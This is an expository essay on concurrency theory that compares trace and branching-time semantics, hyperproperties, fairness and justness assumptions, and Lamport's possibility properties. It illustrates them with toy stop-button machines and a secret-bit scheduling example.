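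The original tree doesn't show who makes the choices either. Van Glabbeek points out that a transition system needn't specify how a process chooses between alternatives or whether the alternatives have probabilities. If an action needs the environment's cooperation, a step labelled with that action means only that it can occur in some environment.

We can keep track of this with Abramsky's model of a process as a game between a Player (the system) and an Opponent (its environment). A deterministic transducer is then a strategy for the Player, represented by the set of possible plays. Our repair moves the coin from the Player's side to the Opponent's, so the Opponent now includes both the person and the coin, which needn't share a purpose.

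In systems with both probabilities and open choices, theorists often have a scheduler make the open choices. *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (2014) describes the scheduler, also called an adversary, as an external entity that selects the next action based on the current state and the past history. Applying a scheduler to a process leaves a purely random process. In the most widely used definition of trace equivalence for such systems, every scheduler for one process must have a counterpart for the other that gives each trace the same probability.

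Whether our machines are equivalent by this definition depends on what the scheduler controls. Suppose it makes every choice in both machines, including whether to obey each "stop". A scheduler that makes the flaky-or-deaf machine deaf then has a counterpart that makes the flaky machine ignore every "stop", so the two machines are equivalent. But suppose a fair coin decides whether a flaky machine obeys each "stop", and the scheduler chooses only the presses and the mode. No scheduler can make the plain flaky machine ignore ten stops in a row with probability greater than 1 in 1,024. The flaky-or-deaf machine ignores all ten with certainty when the scheduler makes it deaf, so the two machines are no longer equivalent.

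Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2022), in *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, extend the subset construction to this mixed case. Their merged states can combine open choices with probabilities, and each sequence of labels still leads to exactly one merged state. They can then assign each trace the greatest and smallest probability with which the system can perform it. With a fair coin, the trace on/stop, off/go has probability 1/2 in the flaky machine if someone presses those buttons. In the flaky-or-deaf machine, its probability ranges from 0 to 1/2, depending on the mode. The smallest value, 0, shows that the machine may be deaf; a plain list of possible traces leaves this out.

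### Are traces enough once the description is complete?

The repair suggests that the flaky-or-deaf machine was badly described, and so was not a counterexample to describing systems by their traces. Vardi (2011) takes a similar position in *Branching vs. Linear Time*, arguing from three principles that the linear-time view, on which traces are enough, is the right one. Computer scientists had by then largely stopped looking for a single correct notion of process equivalence and were classifying the many available ones instead.

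The first principle, called contextual equivalence, is that two processes are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the behaviour of a larger system built around them. It rules out observers with special powers, such as copying a process mid-run, unless some ordinary context could do the same. The second principle is that the description of a process must specify all relevant aspects of its behaviour. The third is that observable behaviour must appear in the process's inputs and outputs.

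Nain and Vardi (2009), in *Trace Semantics is Fully Abstract*, apply these principles to transducers, the type of machine Milner started from. A semantics is fully abstract if it equates two processes exactly when no context can distinguish them. Trace semantics was already known to be fully abstract for nondeterministic transducers, and Nain and Vardi extend this result to probabilistic and asynchronous ones. Their position implies that if two transducers differ only in when they make internal choices, no context will reveal the difference, and it doesn't require a modeller to remove every such choice.

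The principles work well for the textbook pair, a.b + a.c and a.(b + c). The expression a.b + a.c doesn't specify what happens if someone asks for c in the branch where only b is possible. A complete description of a physical device would include its response, perhaps a light that reads "no". Once we add that response, the trace "a, then c, then no" belongs to a.b + a.c but not to a.(b + c), so the earlier agreement between their traces looks like the result of an incomplete model.

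The same answer doesn't work for our two machines. They already respond to every press with a lamp, so their descriptions have no such gap, yet they have the same traces. It seems odd to call the machines the same when only one can become impossible to stop, even though a defender of traces could answer that no context can tell them apart and that this is what equivalence should mean.

The missing information may be the traces' probabilities. Suppose a flaky machine obeys each "stop" with probability 1/2, and the flaky-or-deaf machine has a 10 per cent chance of being deaf. The plain flaky machine then ignores ten stops in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and the flaky-or-deaf machine about once in ten. Someone who sees a flaky-or-deaf machine ignore ten stops in a row should be about 99 per cent confident that it is deaf. Traces with their probabilities therefore distinguish the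 two machines, which fits Nain and Vardi's claim.

But probabilities don't expose every hidden mode. Suppose another machine has no modes and only counts the stops it has ignored. We set its chance of heeding each "stop" equal to that of a flaky-or-deaf machine with the same history. That chance is 45 per cent for the first "stop", 41 per cent for the second if it ignored the first, and 35 per cent for the third if it ignored both. It falls to about 0.4 per cent by the eleventh but never reaches zero.

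This machine assigns every trace the same probability as the flaky-or-deaf machine does. But while it is running, it can always reach a halt from its actual state, whereas a deaf machine has no branch that leads to a halt.

The two systems are interchangeable for the person pressing the buttons, because after any history her next "stop" is equally likely to work on either one. This makes them equivalent under Vardi's first principle.

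A technician deciding whether to replace the machine's receiver, by contrast, needs to know whether the machine is deaf, because a replacement would help if it is and might be pointless if it isn't. Under Nain and Vardi's second principle, the modeller can declare the receiver's state relevant and add it to the inputs or outputs, so that the traces differ. However, the principle doesn't determine which aspects are relevant, and here that depends on who is asking.

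Van Glabbeek starts from that dependence on the user. In his survey, he writes that process theory should find out which semantics suits which application rather than look for the "true" one. His note *What is branching time semantics and why to use it?* defends branching time against equivalences that are fully abstract for some notion of observability, the kind that Nain and Vardi recommend. He keeps the tree because comparing systems by it gives results that don't depend on anyone's equipment. That reason applies to the technician, who can open a machine that its user can only operate.

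Milner's approach also keeps the hidden choice. Abramsky explains that Milner wanted to describe how processes behave when combined, so he cared about contexts as much as Nain and Vardi do. But in his approach, a nondeterministic transducer returns a set of pairs, each containing an output and everything the process could do afterwards. Two such sets are equal only if their continuations match, and the resulting equivalence is bisimilarity. The deaf mode therefore remains visible as a separate continuation, even if nobody names the cause of the deafness or turns it into an input.

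Caltais notes that bisimilarity can be too fine for verifying a system, and that a coarser congruence lets engineers reduce the system further before they check it. But the finer description seems safer for claims about whether a halt is possible from the actual state. If a modeller includes the deaf mode as an internal choice but keeps only the traces, a halt will always look possible. The tree would show the problem, but only if the modeller knew about the deaf mode.

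## Does recording the whole state in each trace restore the branching?

So far, traces have recorded only presses and lamps. If a modeller also records the machine's internal state at each step, the deaf mode appears in the trace, and conditions that seemed to need a tree become conditions on traces. This explains how two claims from the security literature that seem to contradict each other can both be true.

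Focardi and Gorrieri (2001), in *Classification of Security Properties*, study how information leaks between users of a shared computer. For example, a program with access to secrets can alternately fill and empty a shared disk while a program without access keeps trying to write to it. The second program reads each "disk full" error as a 1 and each successful write as a 0, so it receives the secret without opening a forbidden file. Focardi and Gorrieri propose to call a system secure if it looks the same to ordinary users whatever privileged users do. By "looks the same" they mean weakly bisimilar, because a comparison of traces can miss a deadlock. If we forbid c in both processes of the textbook pair a.b + a.c and a.(b + c), their traces still agree, but only a.b + a.c can now get stuck after a.

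Clarkson and Schneider credit Focardi and Gorrieri with showing that definitions based on bisimilarity can express more than definitions based on traces. Yet they also write Focardi and Gorrieri's bisimilarity-based security condition as a hyperproperty. They explain in two short notes that both claims hold because they concern different kinds of trace. Focardi and Gorrieri's traces are sequences of labels, whereas Clarkson and Schneider's are sequences of states, which may contain anything the modeller needs. Clarkson and Schneider agree that their construction would fail if traces held only labels, which they call an "impoverished notion of state".

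### Writing the state into the trace

A machine has a set S of states, a set L of labels, and labelled steps between states. A state-recording trace is an endless sequence (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), … of pairs from S × L such that, for every i, the machine has a step labelled aᵢ from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. Each pair records the machine's current state and the label of the step it takes next. The name distinguishes these traces from the visible traces of the earlier sections.

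The flaky-or-deaf machine has four states: new, running, deaf and halted. When someone switches it on, it takes a silent step from new to either running or deaf. Suppose she then presses "stop" twice. The possible traces begin like this:

| Visible trace | State-recording trace |
|---|---|
| on/stop, on/stop | (new, silent), (running, on/stop), (running, on/stop) |
| on/stop, on/stop | (new, silent), (deaf, on/stop), (deaf, on/stop) |
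| on/stop, off/stop | (new, silent), (running, on/stop), (halted, off/stop) |

The top two rows have the same visible trace, but the state-recording traces show which mode the machine is in. The plain flaky machine has no trace like the one in the middle row.

We can also recover the machine's steps from these traces. In an appendix, Clarkson and Schneider define a step from s to s′ as possible if some trace contains s immediately followed by s′. If we also read the labels, we find that on/go and on/stop both lead from deaf back to deaf, and that no step leads from deaf to halted. Together, these steps make up the part of the machine that its runs can reach, and unfolding that part gives the tree.

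Any branching-time property therefore becomes a condition on the set of state-recording traces. Clarkson and Schneider treat Focardi and Gorrieri's condition this way. Their hyperproperty contains a trace set if some labelled transition system has exactly those traces and satisfies the condition. The same construction works for any condition on transition systems, so it seems that the recorded states supply the branching information and the hyperproperty only restates the condition in terms of trace sets.

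The flaky-or-deaf machine satisfied, despite its deaf mode, the hyperproperty that every partial run matches the start of some trace that ends in a halt. Once the traces include states, the same hyperproperty correctly fails, because any trace that agrees with a deaf run also contains "deaf", and none of these traces ever shows the lamp off.

Recording states also distinguishes the flaky-or-deaf machine from the machine that counts the stops it has ignored, even though each visible trace has the same probability in both.

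The construction admits only endless traces, so a run that reaches a state with no next step would be missing from the set. Every run in the textbook pair ends after at most two steps, so both processes would have an empty trace set. To avoid this, the modeller can add an idle step that repeats the final state forever, as Clarkson and Schneider do. Our machines don't need this adjustment because they accept every press.

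### When do the steps determine the runs?

We recovered the tree by reading individual steps from the traces. To recover the traces from the steps, we have to assume that the machine can produce every endless path that its steps allow. Emerson (1983), in *Alternative semantics for temporal logics*, worked out which sets of paths contain exactly the endless paths that some set of steps allows.

We can set the labels aside by treating them as part of the state, so that a path is an endless sequence of states. Let X be a set of paths. X comes from a step relation R if it contains exactly those sequences in which R links each state to the next. R must give every state at least one next state. As Emerson and Halpern report the theorem, X comes from a step relation exactly when it meets three conditions:

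- X is suffix closed if removing the first state from any path in X leaves a path in X.
- X is fusion closed if, whenever two paths in X pass through the same state, we can follow one path up to that state and the other path afterwards, and the result is also in X.
- X is limit closed if it contains every endless sequence whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of paths in X.

Each set in this table violates one condition and satisfies the other two:

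| Condition violated | Set of paths | Missing path | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix closure | only a b b b … | b b b … | What can happen depends on when the run started |
| Fusion closure | a c d d d …, b c e e e …, and all their suffixes | a c e e e … | What can follow c depends on how the run reached it |
| Limit closure | any finite number of a's, including none, then b forever | a a a … | A rule about whole endless runs, such as fairness, excludes a path |

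To prove the theorem, let R link two states whenever one immediately follows the other somewhere in X, and take any sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that follows R. The pair s₀, s₁ occurs in some path in X. By suffix closure we can remove everything before it, so some path in X begins with s₀, s₁. The pair s₁, s₂ also occurs in some path in X, and fusing the two paths at s₁ gives a path in X that begins with s₀, s₁, s₂. Repeating this step shows that every finite beginning of the sequence is the beginning of a path in X. By limit closure, X then contains the whole sequence. Conversely, the set of all paths that follow a step relation clearly meets the three conditions.

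Emerson and Halpern point out that suffix closure, the only one of these conditions that Lamport required, doesn't make the future depend only on the current state. In the example with paths through c, removing a path's first state always leaves a path in the set, but the current state c doesn't determine whether d or e may come next.

Our flaky-or-deaf machine violates suffix closure, because every run starts in the new state and removing that state leaves a run that starts elsewhere. This is harmless because, when all paths start in the same state, fusion closure and limit closure are enough to guarantee that X contains every path the steps allow from there. Clarkson and Schneider's general construction avoids the issue by letting traces begin in any state. Their version for state machines keeps only the traces that begin in the initial state.

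A failure of fusion closure can reveal that the modeller has left something out of the state. For example, a machine might halt only on the second "stop", while the modeller records only "running" or "halted". In one trace, (running, on/stop) occurs twice in a row and then the machine halts. If we fuse the trace with itself, joining the first occurrence to what follows the second, we get a run that halts after a single "stop". The machine can't do this, so "running" must cover two different states.

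However, a set that passes the test may still have incomplete states. If the modeller writes "running" for the deaf state too, the flaky-or-deaf machine gets the same traces as a flaky machine with a silent first step. That set is closed under fusion and limits, but its traces no longer show the deaf mode. So meeting the closure conditions doesn't prove that the traces record the whole state.

### Can a logic detect these conditions?

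In *R-Generability, and Definability in Branching Time Logics*, Dam (1992) showed that branching-time logics such as CTL* cannot in general define any of the three closure conditions, or the property of coming from a step relation. A logic defines a condition if it has a formula that is valid in exactly the structures meeting that condition.

Dam obtained better results for structures that already meet some of the conditions. A formula can define suffix closure among structures that are limit closed or fusion closed, and fusion closure among structures that are both limit closed and suffix closed. He also showed that these restrictions are necessary. No formula defines limit closure, even among structures that are both fusion closed and suffix closed.

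A formula can still separate particular structures. For example, "Every run eventually reaches b" is true of the set in the last row of the table but becomes false if we add the endless run of a's. Dam's result means that no single formula can do this for all structures, so an engineer who wants to know whether a fairness condition is excluding runs generally has to look at the system's specification.

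Some logics drop limit closure on purpose. *Sublogics of a Branching Time Logic of Robustness* contrasts CTL*, which allows every path through a structure, with a "bundled" variant that allows only a chosen collection of paths.

### The same tree with fewer runs

Limit closure matters in practice because engineers often assume that some endless runs won't happen. For example, the manufacturer of the flaky machine guarantees that if someone presses "stop" infinitely often, one of the presses will eventually work. This doesn't rule out any finite history, because however many presses have failed, the next one might fail too. The tree of finite histories therefore stays the same, but the trace set loses every endless trace in which "stop" keeps recurring and the lamp stays on.

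The tree therefore doesn't determine the traces. The statement "If someone presses stop forever, the machine eventually halts" is true with the guarantee and false without it, and an engineer who has only the tree can't tell whether the guarantee holds.

In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) describe the purpose of fairness assumptions as removing infinite runs without changing the finite partial ones. They require every finite partial run to have at least one fair continuation, a condition they call feasibility, and reject any notion of fairness that doesn't meet it. If a designer adds her own fairness requirement, the tree contains only the part of her specification that generates the transition system. It omits the part that determines which of the system's infinite paths count as runs.

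They define fairness using tasks, which are sets of steps. A task is enabled in a state if one of its steps starts there. An endless run is weakly fair if every task that stays enabled from some point onwards occurs infinitely often. It is strongly fair if every task that is enabled infinitely often, even with interruptions, occurs infinitely often.

To express the manufacturer's guarantee in these terms, we need to split the machine's response into two steps. When someone presses "stop", the flaky machine goes to an intermediate state, from which a silent step takes it either to halted or back to running. We take the silent step to halted as the only task. If someone presses "stop" forever and the machine returns to running each time, this task is enabled after each press and disabled in between. The run is weakly fair because the task never stays enabled, but it isn't strongly fair because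 the task is enabled infinitely often and never occurs. The guarantee is therefore a strong fairness assumption.

Without the intermediate state, the step to halted would be available whenever the machine was running, even while someone was pressing "go". Weak fairness would then exclude the run in which someone presses "go" forever, so we would have assumed that the person must eventually press "stop".

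These definitions also explain why the guarantee separates the flaky machine from the flaky-or-deaf one. In the deaf state, the step to halted is never enabled. Even strong fairness therefore doesn't require that step to occur, and the machine can still ignore "stop" forever.

We could try to extend the guarantee to the deaf mode by requiring that endless presses of "stop" always lead to a halt. Van Glabbeek and Höfner discuss an early notion of fairness of this type, in which a persistent request must eventually get a response. They warn that it may fail the feasibility test, because the response might never be enabled. Our requirement passes only because the person can press "go" forever once the machine is deaf without breaking any rule. The requirement would restrict her behaviour instead of the machine's, by assuming that she eventually gives up pressing "stop".

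Whether the original guarantee is reasonable depends on why the machine ignores stops. If it obeys each "stop" with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the probability that it ignores an endless series is zero. The counting machine, however, has the same trace probabilities as a flaky-or-deaf machine with a 10 per cent chance of being deaf, so it ignores an endless series of stops with probability 10 per cent. Its tree still allows a halt from every running state, so we can't infer from the tree that repeated stops must eventually halt the machine.

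### Same steps, different components

Bisimilar descriptions can also have different fair runs. In an example from van Glabbeek and Höfner, one thread of a program sets a number y to 0, and the other keeps adding 1 to y as long as y is positive. We can draw the program with two states, "positive" and "zero". If we treat each arrow as a task, the arrow to zero stays enabled while y is positive, so every fair run eventually takes it. But we can also draw a separate state for each value of y, each with its own arrow to zero. Each of these arrows is then enabled only once, so a run that counts upwards forever is fair. The second drawing is an unfolding of the first, so the two are bisimilar.

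The flaky machine has the same problem if we define its tasks on the tree. Each point in the tree has its own arrows, so each arrow to halted is enabled only once, and a fairness rule that treats each arrow as a task excludes nothing. Van Glabbeek and Höfner avoid this by defining tasks from labels, program instructions or components, which the tree inherits when we unfold the machine.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner argue that ordinary implementations often aren't fair and that assuming fairness carelessly can yield false results. They propose a weaker assumption called justness. Roughly, it means that a component that can act without waiting for the others eventually will, unless something it depends on changes first.

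Suppose someone has pressed "stop" on a machine that has one of two designs. In the first, a single controller repeatedly chooses between doing another piece of work and cutting the power. In the second, the controller only does the work, and a separate circuit cuts the power. Both designs have the same transition system: a working state with a loop labelled "work" and a step labelled "cut" to the halted state. If we assume justness, the separate circuit must eventually cut the power, but the single controller may keep working forever.

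*Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) presents two programs with this feature. They are bisimilar, but under justness only one is certain to set a variable x to 1. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) attributes the difficulty to labelled transition systems, which don't represent components. If two programs have the same transition system, no comparison based on transition systems can distinguish them. For a claim that a machine will stop, this gap seems more serious than the one in the flaky example, because the missing information is about how the machine is built.

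Engineers can also put the assumption into the property they check. Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, provide template formulas for this in the modal μ-calculus, a logic for properties of transition systems. The templates cover progress, justness and several kinds of fairness. Progress is the minimal assumption that a system doesn't stop in a state where it could take another step. Spronck and her co-authors warn that writing such formulas by hand is difficult and error-prone, and they proved their templates correct.

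From a set of infinite traces that record whole states, we can recover the tree and also tell which runs a fairness assumption excludes. If the assumption is feasible, every reachable step still occurs in some fair run, so we can recover the steps and the tree as before.

### What does it cost to record states?

State-recording traces depend on the names and number of the machine's states. The reliable machine with two states and its version with three states are bisimilar. But if someone presses "stop" and then "go" twice, the two-state machine passes through running, halted and halted, while the three-state version passes through running, just halted and long halted, so their sets of state-recording traces differ. Even renaming "halted" to "off" would change the set.

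Comparing these sets is therefore a poor way to check whether two machines behave alike. Recording states also allows hyperproperties about irrelevant details, such as "the machine uses at most two states". A modeller who wants a condition on behaviour has to check that it gives the same result for any two bisimilar machines. The condition about halting passes this check, because it uses states only to determine what can still happen and otherwise refers only to the lamp.

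We could remove the dependence on names by giving all bisimilar states the same name. Bisimilar machines would then have the same traces. But to assign the names, the modeller must first compare the trees that start from each state, so each name stands for an entire tree. The traces then contain the branching because the modeller has encoded it in every state's name.

An outside observer can't collect traces that record the whole state. Focardi and Gorrieri leave states out because they want to compare systems by what an external observer can distinguish. Clarkson and Schneider's theory includes observers who see the states a system produces, which is reasonable when those states are outputs or events. For the flaky-or-deaf machine, such an observer could read "deaf" directly from the record, but the person pressing the buttons can't. Traces that record states therefore have to come from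 the design or from someone with access to the inside.

Even someone with inside access sees only the steps the machine happens to take. Clarkson and Schneider point out that no finite set of partial runs can show that a system violates Focardi and Gorrieri's security condition, because further runs could always make the system satisfy it.

The modeller also has to decide what the whole state includes. If a flaky machine tosses a fresh coin at each "stop", its state while running is just "running". If it instead draws its whole list of tosses at startup, the unused tosses are also part of its state, because they affect what it can do next.

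## Are hyperproperties and branching-time properties rivals?

If traces record whole states, we can restate every branching-time property as a hyperproperty. If they record only presses and lamps, we can't restate them all, as the flaky and flaky-or-deaf machines show. The usual branching-time logics, in turn, can't express hyperproperties such as "the same presses always give the same lamps". Computer scientists working on security needed both kinds of property, and they worked out how the two relate by comparing four logics.

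### Four logics

All four logics combine statements about a single step, such as "the lamp is off", with words like "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". They differ in which runs a formula can refer to.

Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) has no quantifiers over runs. A formula describes one trace, and a system satisfies the formula if all its traces do. CTL*, the branching-time logic that Emerson and Halpern defended, adds the phrases "on every path from the current state" and "on some path from the current state", which may appear anywhere in a formula. A path is a run through the system's states.

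*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extends LTL to HyperLTL and CTL* to HyperCTL* by naming the quantified paths, such as π and π′, so that a formula can compare them at the same step. HyperLTL requires all quantifiers to be at the front of the formula, while HyperCTL* allows them anywhere. A path introduced in the middle of a HyperCTL* formula starts from the current state of the path named just before it.

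| Logic | Quantifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | None | Always: if someone presses "stop", the lamp is off at the next step |
| CTL* | Over unnamed paths, anywhere in the formula | On every path, always: on some path from here, the lamp is eventually off |
| HyperLTL | Over named traces, all at the front | For all π and π′: if the presses always agree, the lamps always agree |
| HyperCTL* | Over named paths, anywhere in the formula | For all π, after one step: for all π′ from here, π and π′ show the same value at the next step |

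The reliable machine satisfies the HyperLTL example and the flaky machine doesn't. Security researchers call this kind of condition observational determinism. In their version, a program has public and secret inputs, and what an outsider can observe must depend only on the public ones.

The HyperCTL* example from Clarkson and colleagues is a program that makes two successive choices. The first determines whether a visible variable will become 0 or 1, and the second picks between two identical instructions for setting it. Someone who sees the variable can work out the first choice but not the second. The formula expresses this by comparing only the runs that are still possible after the first choice, and Clarkson and colleagues state that no HyperLTL formula is equivalent to it.

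### Why can't CTL* compare two runs?

CTL* has quantifiers over paths, but using two of them is not enough to express observational determinism. In "on every path, on every path, φ", the condition φ applies only to the path chosen last. Finkbeiner's survey *Temporal Hyperproperties* explains that nested quantifiers can relate only a finite amount of information about two paths, namely which subformulas are true on each. Observational determinism requires comparing two infinite sequences of outputs.

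Finkbeiner and Rabe (2014) give a proof in *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics*. Suppose that some CTL* formula φ is true of exactly the systems with observational determinism. Take an infinite series of systems K₁, K₂, K₃, … that receive no inputs. Each Kᵢ has only one run, in which a light flashes once, at step i. A system with only one run can't violate observational determinism, so φ is true of them all.

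Since φ has finitely many subformulas, only finitely many combinations of them can be true one step after the start, so two of the systems, Kᵢ and Kⱼ, must have the same combination. We can join these two at the start, so that the combined system begins by silently choosing one of the two runs. Its initial state has the same label as before, and every next state satisfies the same subformulas as before, so φ is still true. But the combined system has two runs with the same inputs and different flashes, which violates observational determinism, so φ can't exist.

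LTL cannot express observational determinism, for a simpler reason. Any LTL formula for it would have to be false of some trace, because otherwise every system would satisfy the formula. But a system with only that trace is observationally deterministic and would violate the formula.

### Which systems can each logic tell apart?

A logic can separate two systems if one of its formulas is true of one system and false of the other. Finkbeiner and Rabe determine which pairs of systems each of the two new logics can separate.

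Two systems with the same traces satisfy the same HyperLTL formulas, however many traces a formula compares. This is because HyperLTL's quantifiers range over the trace set, and nothing else in the definition of truth refers to the system. Conversely, LTL can distinguish finite-state systems with different trace sets, so HyperLTL can too, since it includes LTL.

HyperCTL* separates two systems only if they aren't bisimilar. If we evaluate a formula on two bisimilar systems, then whenever a quantifier picks a path in one system, the other is in a matching state and can match the path step by step. Matching paths have the same labels, and they still match after we remove the first step from both, so "next" and "until" give the same results in both systems. This holds however many paths the formula names, so the formula has the same truth value in both. HyperCTL* includes CTL*, which can already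 separate finite-state systems that aren't bisimilar, so the two logics separate the same pairs of finite-state systems.

HyperCTL* can express more conditions than CTL*, but it separates no more systems. The proof about the flashing lights shows how this happens. CTL* can separate K₃ from the system that joins K₃ and K₅, using the formula "on some path, the light flashes at step 5". It can also separate any other such pair, but with a different formula each time. No single CTL* formula distinguishes all systems that have observational determinism from those that don't.

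The logics therefore differ in two independent ways:

| | One run at a time | Several runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Separates systems only by their traces | LTL | HyperLTL |
| Also separates systems by their branching | CTL* | HyperCTL* |

Neither HyperLTL nor CTL* can express everything the other can. The claim "from every reachable state a halt can be reached" is true of the flaky machine and false of the flaky-or-deaf machine, so no HyperLTL formula about their visible traces can express it. CTL* can express it, but not observational determinism. *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two-way classification for a larger family of logics.

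### One secret bit and two schedulers

Finkbeiner and Rabe illustrate the need for both dimensions with a program of three processes. Process 1 reads a secret bit, process 2 prints 0 and process 3 prints 1. Each process runs once, in an order a scheduler chooses. An outsider sees only the printed digits, which are either 01 or 10, and shouldn't be able to learn the secret from them.

In one design the scheduler chooses the next process at each step, and in the other it commits to the whole order in advance. The step-by-step design can leak the secret bit when process 1 runs first, because the program has then read the bit before the scheduler chooses between processes 2 and 3. If the scheduler picks the order that prints 01 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, anyone who knows this rule can infer the bit from the output. A scheduler that commits in advance can't leak the bit this way, because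 it fixes the order before the program reads anything.

When process 1 runs first, there are four possible rules for the order of the digits:

| Output for secret 0 | Output for secret 1 | Leaks the secret? | Available step by step? | Available in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| 01 | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 01 | yes | yes | no |

Yet the two designs have the same trace set. Six possible orders and two possible secrets make twelve traces, even if we record the secret when process 1 reads it. The step-by-step scheduler can produce all twelve because every choice is open to it. The scheduler that commits in advance can too, because it may commit to any order and either secret may then arrive.

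Any HyperLTL formula must therefore give the same result for both designs. The formula "all traces have the same output" is false of both, so it wrongly rejects the safe design. A looser condition, modelled on what Clarkson and colleagues call generalized noninterference, requires that for any two traces, some trace has the secret of one and the digit order of the other. Both designs satisfy it, so it fails to detect the leak.

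A HyperCTL* formula gives the right result for both designs. It requires that, whenever process 1 is about to run, any two paths from that state have the same output. In the step-by-step design, this fails when process 1 runs first, because one path prints 01 and another prints 10. If process 1 runs second or third, at most one digit is left to print, so the paths can't differ. In the other design, the scheduler has already fixed the order whenever process 1 is about to run, so all paths from that state have the same output whichever secret arrives.

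The step-by-step design violates the formula even if the actual scheduler ignores the secret. This seems right, because the model doesn't include the scheduler's rule and so doesn't exclude the two rules that leak.

CTL* would also be enough for this small program, because we could list the possible outputs and require that all paths from the state print 01, or all print 10, and so on. But we couldn't write such a list for a program that produces output forever, so we would need to name two paths and compare them. Recording the committed order in the trace would also distinguish the designs, much as recording the mode distinguishes the deaf machine.

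Finkbeiner and Rabe conclude that branching and comparing runs serve different purposes. Branching shows when new information enters a system, which in this example is when process 1 reads the secret, while comparing runs shows whether that information later reaches an output.

### Can a trace set show what is always possible?

In 1980, Lamport had proved that no formula of his linear-time logic means "P is always possible". Nearly two decades later, Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, pointed out that we can still define the claim separately for each system. Let Π be the set of infinite runs that the system allows. P is always possible if:

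Every finite beginning ρ of a run in Π has a continuation τ such that ρ followed by τ is in Π and P is true at some point in τ.

So wherever we interrupt an allowed run, some allowed run starts the same way and later reaches P. This is a hyperproperty, because we can't check one run without knowing which others exist. If P is "the lamp is off", this property is the halting condition we applied to the trace sets of our machines.

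CTL* expresses the corresponding branching-time claim as "at every point on every path, some path from here eventually satisfies P". This formula doesn't compare paths, because the new path starts from the current state. A trace set has no states to start from, so Lamport's formula has to use the beginning of the run.

The two claims agree if the beginning fixes the state up to bisimilarity. All the states the system might have reached then have the same continuations, so if one of them can reach P, the actual state can too. Conversely, if every state can reach P, Lamport's formula holds as long as every finite run has an allowed continuation.

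The claims can also agree when the visible beginning doesn't determine the machine's state. After a single "stop", the flaky machine may be running or halted, and these states aren't bisimilar. But the lamp can go off from both, so the trace set gives the right answer. It gives the wrong answer for the flaky-or-deaf machine because one of the states consistent with the visible beginning can't reach a halt.

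Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, returns to the subject and distinguishes two meanings of "it is always possible for users to enter input". It may mean that they can enter input in every reachable state, or that from every reachable state some series of steps leads to one where they can. If the reliable machine had a closed cover over its "stop" button, for example, pressing "stop" would be possible only in the second, weaker sense, because someone would have to open the cover first.

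Lamport insists in the book that a possibility condition is "not a property". This doesn't conflict with calling it a hyperproperty, because he uses "property" for a condition on a single run, what we call a trace property. He values possibility conditions mainly as checks that a model is accurate.

### Proving that a state stays within reach

Proof methods for linear-time logic usually show that something happens on every run, whereas a possibility claim requires only that a suitable run exists. Lamport found a way to prove possibility claims with the same methods.

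His example has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, may change y by 1 instead. A fairness condition requires the system to keep taking steps forever. We want to prove that y = 17 is always possible. It isn't inevitable, because x could keep growing and y would then never change.

Informally, we can bring x back to 0 from any state and then move y to 17, which takes |x| + |17 − y| steps. For example, if x = 3 and y = 5, this takes 3 + 12 = 15 steps.

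To turn this into a proof about whole runs, Lamport uses the closure of Π, which contains every infinite sequence whose finite beginnings can all be continued to runs in Π. The closure therefore adds any limits missing from Π. In the example, it adds the sequences that stop changing, which the fairness condition had excluded. A specification is machine closed if its closure contains exactly the sequences that obey its starting condition and its rules for steps. The fairness condition then excludes no finite beginning, a property van Glabbeek and Höfner call feasibility.

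The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a set of helpful steps. Here, a helpful step moves x towards 0 or, if x is already 0, moves y towards 17.
2. Consider only the sequences that obey the rules and, from some point on, contain nothing but helpful steps, taken for as long as any remain. Show that y = 17 keeps being true in each of them. In the example, x reaches 0, y reaches 17, and no helpful step is left, so y stays at 17.
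3. Show that these sequences exclude no finite beginning. They don't, because the helpful steps may start at any time, so we can let any beginning finish before they start.
4. Take any finite beginning of an allowed run. By step 3, one of the special sequences starts with it, and by step 2, that sequence later reaches y = 17. Cut the sequence off there. Because the specification is machine closed, some allowed run continues from the cut.

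The cut is necessary because the special sequence stays in the same state once it reaches 17, which the original fairness condition forbids. The cut also means the method needs a target we can recognise after finitely many steps, such as "y is 17" but not "x never returns to 0".

Lamport also proved that the method is complete, assuming we can express the relevant conditions and prove the ordinary facts about single steps. If P is always possible, every reachable state has a minimum number of steps to P, and we can choose the steps that reduce this number as the helpful steps.

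His book gives a shorter version. We add a fairness condition that rules out no finite beginning of a run, and prove that P is true infinitely often on every run that meets the condition. The condition leaves the reachable states unchanged, so P must be reachable from all of them.

For the reliable machine, we can assume that someone who has infinitely many chances to press "stop" eventually does. Every run then halts, and the assumption still allows every finite beginning of a run, so a halt was always possible even without it. We need the assumption only for the proof, so nobody actually has to press "stop". No suitable assumption exists for the flaky-or-deaf machine with its mode recorded, because making every run halt would exclude the beginnings in which the machine is already deaf.

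### Does hiding a variable make a difference?

In the 1998 paper, Lamport writes that hiding a variable doesn't change whether a system satisfies a possibility property, provided that the property doesn't mention the variable. He therefore leaves hiding out of the rest of the paper.

We can test the remark on the flaky-or-deaf machine by hiding its mode. Let P be "the lamp is off", which doesn't mention the mode. Suppose the machine is deaf and someone has pressed "stop" twice:

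| What the run records | Beginning of the run | Can an allowed run continue it until the lamp is off? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, presses and lamp | deaf; on/stop, on/stop | No |
| Presses and lamp | on/stop, on/stop | Yes, in flaky mode |

Lamport's formula is therefore false when the mode is visible and true when it is hidden, because hiding the mode means the continuation can use a different mode from the run we interrupted. The remark is wrong if we apply his own formula to the visible runs.

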